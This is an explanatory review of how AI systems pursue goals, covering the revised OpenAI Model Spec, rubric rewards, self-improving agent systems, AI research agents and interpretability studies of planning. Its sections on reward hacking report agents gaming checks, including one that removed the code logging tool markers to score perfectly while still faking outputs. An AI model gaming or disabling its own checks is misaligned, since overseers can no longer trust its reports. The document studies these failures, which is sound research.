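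OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new Spec keeps a chain of command and firm safety boundaries, adds guidance on using memories and other context, and drops most of the detailed rules about style.

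The change may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This weakness matters more as judgement replaces rules, because examples are one of the few ways to show good judgement.

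Better models make some rules unnecessary. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, which OpenAI says they now learn to do through reinforcement learning. Models still need a rule about whose instructions take priority, because it settles a disagreement that better reasoning wouldn't remove.

Both documents describe how models are meant to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that the models in use don't yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI gave several reasons in its March post, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. Newer models comply better in OpenAI's tests. The company considers most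 of this improvement real, although the tests are slightly unfair to older models because they use recent rules.

OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written policies before they answer. These models use the policies explicitly, but to choose an answer rather than to derive a plan from "be helpful".

### Splitting a good answer into parts

Developers use another form of decomposition when they train models with rubrics. They split the description of a good answer into weighted criteria, and a judge checks the answer against each one. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

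*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. The table uses these weights to score two answers to the traveller. One recommends Tuesday's flight, and the other, which is shorter, says only "Take Monday's flight. Shall I book it?"

| Criterion | Weight | Tuesday's flight | Monday's flight |
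|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The flight lands before the operation | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The answer asks whether the budget can stretch | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| The answer suggests a hotel near the hospital | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The agent doesn't pay before the traveller agrees | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Both answers score 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, even though the longer one would make the traveller miss the operation. The longer answer makes up the lost points by asking about money and naming a hotel.

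Even so, rubrics can work better than asking a judge for a single overall score. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions with different kinds of reward. They then tested it on 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that comes with criteria written by physicians:

| How the judge scored answers during training | HealthBench score |
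|---|---:|
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| One overall score, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain overall score by 12 percentage points, but just showing the judge a good answer produced a gain of almost eight points. In all three rubric conditions, the judge used the whole rubric to decide on one overall score, rather than adding up scores for individual items. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. On a multiple-choice science test, the advantage over a plain overall score was at most about 7% in relative terms.

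Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one general list for every question, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information, but it did worse than rubrics specific to each question. The general list doesn't specify, for example, which facts a doctor needs to get right when answering a question about a fever or calculating a dose.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A model can exploit a rubric by satisfying a careless judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with a weak or a strong judge. Three leading models checked the criteria for which an answer had newly started to earn credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The most common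 mistake was to give full credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

A stronger judge therefore helps a lot, but it can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

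Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the weight in their rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could mislead or bore the reader. Their evidence is correlational, since they didn't train a model on more balanced rubrics. The result also relies on judgments from other language models, not from patients.

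*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. In its experiment, rubric training raised a small medical model's score on detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But the model's score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, about whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

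The rewards encouraged this even before training began. When the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The earlier experiment by Gunjal and colleagues measured the kind of score that went up here, so it could have missed a similar fall in the quality of the main decision.

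Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help, but grouping the criteria did, because an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. In the traveller's rubric, an answer with the late flight gains 0.7/2.9, or 0.24, by asking about the budget. If the arrival time and the budget question form one group, that answer gains nothing by asking, and an answer that gets both right earns the full 1.7/2.9, or 0.59.

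The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, recovering nearly 40% of the loss, without reducing the score on the detailed criteria. Having the judge score the whole list at once, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their most successful version, is simpler and also recovered nearly 40% of it.

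Developers can also stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. With a weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the answers stopped improving according to the stronger checkers, while the training reward kept rising. The method needs no outside judge, but it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

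Other proposals change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in rubrics before training starts.

Whether rubric training makes answers worse depends on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges who saw no rubric preferred the model without rubric training on medical questions, one in about two-thirds of cases and the other in nearly all. On writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model. This may be because extra material does less harm in a story than in advice to a worried parent, who needs to find one instruction quickly.

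## How do systems pursue a goal like "improve yourself"?

Systems that improve themselves start from a narrower goal that somebody has already chosen, because it is hard to judge directly whether an agent has improved. A developer who wants a helpful model can ask people which of two answers they prefer, but two versions of an agent are harder to compare, partly because the one that does better now may be worse at producing the next version. In the most rigorous design, the narrower goal is a mathematical formula. In the systems researchers have built, it is usually a benchmark score, and a program tries out changes and keeps the ones that score well.

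### Changing code only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referential statements inspired it.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which acts on the world, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the rewards it can earn, and whatever its designer knows about its environment. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom specifies that the total reward increases by 3 whenever a particular input arrives. The machine's utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its lifetime.

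The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace all of the code, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one point per step. A rewrite would take 100 steps and double its earnings afterwards, so switching now would bring 900 × 2 = 1,800 points instead of 1,000. But searching for proofs also uses up steps. If the search reaches this rewrite with only 150 steps left, switching would bring 50 × 2 = 100 points and keeping the old code would bring 150, so the machine doesn't switch.

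If the machine leaves its code alone, it also keeps searching. Suppose that with 1,000 steps left, ten more steps of searching would find a rewrite that also takes 100 steps but triples the machine's earnings. Waiting for it would earn 10 + 890 × 3 = 2,680 points, so the machine couldn't prove that it should accept the first rewrite. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine never gets stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, at least as far as its axioms and resources allow it to tell.

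The need for a proof also limits the machine. Gödel showed that no consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can prove every true statement, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some improvements because it couldn't prove them. A machine with limited time and memory would miss many more.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, the effect of a tool for running tests, which seems sure to help a coding agent, depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, and nobody has axioms from which to derive how a language model will use a new tool. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version of the Gödel machine remained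 elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best-known system of that kind dropped the requirement for a proof.

A Gödel machine's designer has to write the reward into its axioms, so even a working one wouldn't settle what "improve yourself" means. Schmidhuber's design handles uncertainty about how to earn more reward, but it assumes that more reward is better.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

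The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with an experiment. It begins with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model never changes. The agent can rewrite only the code around it, and Zhang and colleagues count this as self-improvement because the scaffold is part of the agent. Each round has four steps:

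1. The system picks a parent from an archive of the agents produced so far. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many offspring are less likely.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run and proposes one new feature, such as a better way to edit files.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
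4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten easy checks of basic function and adding more tasks if it does well. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

In step 1, if an agent's chance of being picked were proportional to its score divided by its number of offspring, an agent that solved 40% of tasks and had four offspring would get a weight of 40/4 = 10. One that solved 30% and had one offspring would get 30, so the system would pick the lower-scoring agent three times as often. The real rule is only roughly like this, and it gives every agent some chance of being picked.

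After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better editing tools, ways to manage long contexts, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that these features helped with other language models and other benchmarks, so the agents hadn't merely adapted to one test.

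The full system beat two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made every modification, so becoming a better programmer didn't help the system modify itself. The other had no archive and always built on the latest version. These results suggest that both self-modification by improved agents and the archive contributed to the gain.

Each parent does some ordinary planning when it uses its logs to find a weakness and works out how to fix it, but nothing in the procedure breaks "improve yourself" into a tree of subgoals or plans the sequence of 80 changes. The direction comes from the benchmark and the rule for picking parents, both of which the researchers chose and the agents couldn't alter.

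The system also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state openly, that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible because modifying a scaffold is a coding task, but the benchmark mostly measures fixing bugs from clear reports, which is a different skill from deciding which feature an agent lacks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this by scoring an agent on its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. A mediocre agent can then count as a promising parent if its descendants do well, though their success still has to be measured on some set of tasks.

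### Improving programs for other systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar loop to almost any problem whose solutions a program can score. It keeps a population of programs, uses language models to modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator. The user typically supplies this evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

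Keeping only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill the population with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. The system can keep separate populations, called islands, that develop independently. It can also group programs by features such as length and complexity, so that a short program doesn't have to compete directly with a long one.

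A system can improve part of the process that produces it without setting off rapid growth. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that engineers have used AlphaEvolve for scheduling in data centres, for circuit design and for the code that multiplies matrices. Google uses this matrix code to train Gemini, the family of language models that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one piece of this code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% increase in speed reduces running time by about 19%, so this piece must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. Even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%.

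The user still has to turn a scientific aim into something the evaluator can score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months on this. They kept discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state, and had to adjust the rewards until the system moved towards valid solutions. They specified the goal one draft at a time, much as Simon's architect did.

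*Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a system that rewrites agent scaffolds, or harnesses. The paper notes that changing the scaffold around a fixed language model can produce a sixfold difference in performance on the same benchmark. A coding agent proposes a new scaffold, the system tests it, and the agent uses the results to write the next one. Earlier methods for improving prompts gave the optimiser between 100 and 30,000 tokens of feedback at each step, while the coding agent in Meta-Harness can look through the code, scores and full logs of every earlier attempt. It may need this detail because what a scaffold stores can affect the model's behaviour many steps later, so the final score alone doesn't identify the cause of a failure.

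The developers tested Meta-Harness on text classification, mathematical reasoning and coding. On text classification, its scaffolds were more accurate than those of an earlier system that also learns what to put in the model's context, and used fewer tokens. *HERO* (2026) describes running the loop in practice on four programming benchmarks. GPT-5 proposed three scaffolds per round and diagnosed their faults on 50 or 100 examples. "Improve yourself" has no finishing point, so the budget has to set one. The search ended when the budget ran out, after 4 to 11 rounds, and kept the original scaffold if no new one had scored better.

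Meta-Harness isn't strictly a self-improving system. As *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) points out, it uses a strong outside model, such as the one in Claude Code, to write a scaffold for a different model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* instead trains one model both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold. This 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification.

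### When aiming at a goal leads away from it

All these systems use a score to decide which changes to pursue. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that this can prevent a search from reaching the goal that the score represents. The paper is about evolutionary computation, in which a program generates variations on existing solutions and selects some of them to vary again. If the program always selects the variations closest to the goal, it discards any that look worse now but would have led to the goal later. The paper calls this deception.

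*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less a small change in the score reveals about whether the search is on the right track. Someone trying to make a kettle boil faster can learn something from every prototype, but someone trying to build a computer in 1850 would have learned very little by ranking the machines of the day by how well they computed. They would probably also have ignored research on electricity.

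Their best-known experiment evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, giving each network a limited time to reach the goal. The ordinary search favoured networks whose robots ended closest to the goal. The alternative, novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured networks whose robots ended far from where earlier robots had ended. It scored each network by its robot's average distance from the nearest earlier endpoints, so if the three nearest were 2, 3 and 4 metres away, the score would be 3.

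The hard maze had a dead end right beside the goal. A robot in the dead end might be 10 centimetres from the goal, with a wall in between, while a robot that had started along the correct route might be a metre away. The search for the goal favoured the robot in the dead end and got stuck. Novelty search soon found nothing new there and moved on. It solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the search for the goal solved it in 3 of 40. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search did significantly better at evolving a two-legged robot that could walk.

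These results show that a score can be worse than no score, but the maze was built to be deceptive, and a different score would have made it easier to solve. If the ordinary search had measured distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line, the dead end would have scored badly. But the experimenter would have to know the route already to write that score. Dietterich's example of the room with two doors had the same problem.

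Novelty search also works less well when there are too many ways to be different. Suppose a search runs 250,000 trials. That is enough to try each of 100 distinguishable places in a closed maze 2,500 times, but in an open field with a million places, the search will miss at least three-quarters of them, and it won't favor those near the goal. In a version of the maze with a gap in the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside, and novelty search lost most of its advantage.

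Someone also has to decide what counts as novel. In the maze, the researchers measured novelty by the robot's final position, which suited the task of getting somewhere. If they had rewarded new patterns of wheel movement, a robot could have kept scoring well by twitching on the spot in new rhythms. The researchers also needed a goal test to know when to stop. Novelty search doesn't use the goal to guide the search, but people use some knowledge of the goal when they choose how to measure novelty.

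Woolley and Stanley made this human contribution explicit by having a person watch the robots' behaviour on a screen and select whatever looked interesting, while novelty search helped find new candidates. Other researchers now use language models instead of people to judge what is interesting. A model's judgement may be poor, though, as with the small agent that kept setting itself standard programming exercises.

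The Darwin Gödel Machine combines the two approaches. It uses scores to pick parents but keeps weak agents in an archive in case they lead to something better. A comparison run without the archive did worse, which supports Lehman and Stanley's claim that a search needs stepping stones that don't look like progress. But the successful run still favoured agents that scored well, so the result doesn't support ignoring the objective altogether.

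### How much AI research agents do

AI companies use agents in the research that produces the next generation of models, which is a much larger version of "improve yourself". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are changing the company's own work. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of the tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, with no human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

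If errors came at a constant rate and agents never fixed them, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to 21%. The actual success rate for the longer tasks was 35%. Agents may be repairing their errors, but researchers may also be choosing long tasks that suit agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

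Success also varied greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). This code is probably no harder to test than the monitoring work, because a program can check whether it gives the same output as before and how fast it runs. So a missing goal test is unlikely to explain the gap.

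People still decide what the research is for. OpenAI wrote in September that its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Fortune (2026) reports that high-level research planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers gave to agents, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In November, the company still described humans as "central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*).

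Researchers may keep the planning for themselves because agents do it badly or because they want to stay in control, and the share they delegate isn't enough to tell which. The interviews in OpenAI's November report partly support the first explanation. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

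Anthropic instead estimated how much of its AI research and development work Claude led, and put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. Even a broad prompt is narrower than "improve yourself", because the person who writes it has already decided that the task is worth doing.

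### Higher scores without improvement

A loop that keeps whatever scores well will sometimes keep an agent that was only lucky. Suppose 80 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task. On a test of 100 tasks, their scores will typically vary by about five points. If their scores are independent, the best agent will score about 62%, so the system will seem to have improved by 12 points when it hasn't improved at all. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench, which is too much for luck alone to explain, but luck could account for some of its final score. Testing the winner on new tasks removes this error.

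Fresh tasks don't help if the agent has found a way to fool the test. In another experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted agents to stop pretending to use their tools. Agents sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a successful test without having run anything. The researchers scored them with a program that looked for markers the tools left in the log. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it had been told not to change them. It still produced false outputs, but the checking program could no longer detect them.

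Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve had similar trouble with evaluators that were too loose. If an evaluator for packing circles into a square ignores overlaps smaller than a thousandth of a unit, to allow for rounding errors, a program can make every circle overlap its neighbours by slightly less than that and appear to set a record. The user can fix this by checking the result with exact arithmetic, but only after noticing that the record is false.

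Mathematics allows an exact check, but for most broader goals the evaluator is a person or another model, whose mistakes are harder to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but consistent with the model's weaker results on Epoch AI's own work.

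The risk grows as designers let systems change more of themselves. The agents in the original Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents. Some other systems, such as Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* also studies repairs to the code that evaluates answers. Such repairs are useful when a faulty test rejects correct answers. But a system that can repair tests may also be able to make a fair test easier, and we can't tell from a higher score which it has done.

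Even an accurate score measures only part of what people mean by improvement. The coding benchmarks counted solved tasks, so an agent that solved one more task at ten times the cost would have scored higher. The same problem affects attempts to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

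That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

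## Do trained networks plan without being given a plan?

Many capable systems act without an explicit plan. Either they don't need to plan, or they plan internally, in the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers who looked inside several networks found strong evidence of planning in an agent that plays a puzzle game. The evidence in language models is more mixed, and the best-studied plans in them cover one line of verse.

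### A puzzle-playing agent with no planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game through reinforcement learning, on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. Its designers gave it no planner and no model of what its moves would do, but it had a memory and ran three rounds of computation before each move.

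Agents of this type solve more puzzles when they get extra time to compute. This looks like planning, but it could also come from complicated rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence its actions.

They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. For each square, the agent might represent the direction from which it would next enter that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

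To check, they used probes, which are small programs used to predict something from a network's internal activity. In this agent, each layer of the network has 32 numbers for every square, and the probe has 32 weights for each of the five answers. For each answer, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose a square had only two numbers, 2 and −1. With weights of 3 and 1, "left" would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. With weights of 1 and 2, "never" would score 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the probe would pick "left" over "never".

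Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games, labelling each square by what the agent went on to do, and tested them on 1,000 more. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. A probe this simple can't solve a Sokoban puzzle, so the information about future moves must already have been in the agent's internal activity.

The predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In some games, the agent started with an obvious route for a box and replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be impossible. It extended several paths at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Searching from both ends can save a lot of work because two short searches check far fewer sequences than one long one.

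Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a game, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the paths became better predictions of what the agent later did.

### Why researchers also have to change the activity

A probe may find information that the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's numbers far ahead, although the task needs no planning. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

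Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's activity on the squares of the short route, and the weights for a direction that led onto the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the puzzle the long way. For comparison, they did the same with random weights of similar size:

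| Layer changed | Agent's own route, probe's weights | Agent's own route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random weights varied widely between sets, and the first-layer result for boxes is only moderately better than chance interference. The other results are strong evidence that the agent acts on these plans. The plans also became readable at about the point in training when the agent started to benefit from thinking longer.

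The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes from examples the researchers picked. The network's activity is laid out in a grid that matches the board, which made the plans unusually easy to find. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they don't know whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

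Still, the agent learned to plan because planning earned reward, and nobody gave it any subgoals. An observer who saw only its moves couldn't confidently tell it from Pengi, the penguin-game program that reacted to its surroundings without a plan. So the lack of an explicit plan is weak evidence that a system doesn't plan.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token at a time. When it writes the second line of a couplet, it could choose the rhyme only at the last word, or choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it.

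Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the second method in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated part of the model with 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Given a first line about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

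When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" more often and wrote a different middle to suit it. In 25 other poems, they injected a feature for "green" or "rabbit", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One line about a "peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, injecting "green" had an effect only when done at the line break.

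These results are good evidence that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance and writes towards it, but they don't show how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their approximation missed some features. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are cases where it worked.

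Later studies of open models conflict, partly because researchers use different criteria for what counts as a plan. Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also makes the model choose earlier words that lead up to the later one.

The simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", the model must already represent the word "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. Switching off its "accountant" features made it worse at choosing "an". Strengthening such features in smaller models made them better at choosing "an", so the smaller models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

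While models wrote couplets, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for one rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the words of the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models plan forward in couplets but do little backward planning.

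Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference at a single point near the end of the first line. In one model, this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", altering the middle of the line as well as the rhyme.

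Maar and colleagues also took unaltered second lines, removed the last word, and had each model complete them without the first line. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the lines did lead up to their rhymes to some extent. They call this kind of planning universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

One reason for caution is that these interventions often worked best on the last word of the first line. The model can still attend to that word when it reaches the end of the second line, so changing it may alter the rhyme even if the model hasn't chosen one in advance. The change in the middle of the line is harder to explain this way.

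In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated these possibilities in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the biggest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in the other 13 models, but the same replacement at the last word of the first line usually worked in all but the smallest.

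So most of these models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there, and instead used the earlier rhyming word when they produced the rhyme. Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of poems, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be an accident of sampling. Size alone can't explain it either, because Gemma used the information at the line break and the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't.

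Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to repeat the Claude result with four small models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin describes this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends, not a refutation, since the models were far smaller and the method found features differently.

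Some language models choose a word several words ahead and prepare for it, but many that rhyme competently mostly don't. Such planning may also be easier to find in verse than in other writing. In a control test on ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from how common each word is.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning may be rare in language models because of how they learn. In early training, a model predicts the next word of someone else's text. If the text says "an accountant", the model receives "an" even if it would have written "a", so it never has to deal with the result of its own bad choice. A model that learns by reinforcement has to continue from whatever it wrote. The Sokoban agent also had to continue from its own mistakes, because a box it pushed into a corner stayed there. If this explanation is right, the newest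 models should do more internal planning, because they do much more reinforcement learning, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Learned subgoals in a sequence model

A network might also learn longer units of behaviour without ever combining them into new plans. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found such units and trained a second network to use them.

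Kobayashi and colleagues set their tasks in a grid world and in a simulation of a four-legged robot. The agent had to visit certain coloured locations in the right order, avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. They first trained a sequence model to predict what expert agents would do next. Language models are also sequence models, but this one predicted movements instead of words. The training data contained the experts' observations and actions, with no rewards and no labels for the locations they were heading to.

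The model learned to represent those destinations anyway. A probe could identify an expert's current subgoal from the model's activity, and became more accurate as the expert's movements made the subgoal clearer. The researchers then trained a simple controller for each subgoal to alter activity in the middle of the network. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the model completed sequences of subgoals that were longer than any it had seen in training and arranged in new orders. But people supplied the subgoals and their order in this experiment.

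The next step was a "metacontroller", a network that had to discover the controllers and work out when to switch between them. At each moment, it mixes its current setting with a proposed new one:

new setting = β × proposed setting + (1 − β) × current setting

β sets how far the controller moves from its old settings to the newly proposed ones, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full replacement). For example, a β of 0.25 would move a setting of 2 a quarter of the way to a proposed 6, making it 3. During training, the metacontroller received whole recorded sequences, including the steps after the current one. It learned to keep β close to 0 most of the time and raise it to about 1 when the expert changed subgoals, even though those changes weren't labeled.

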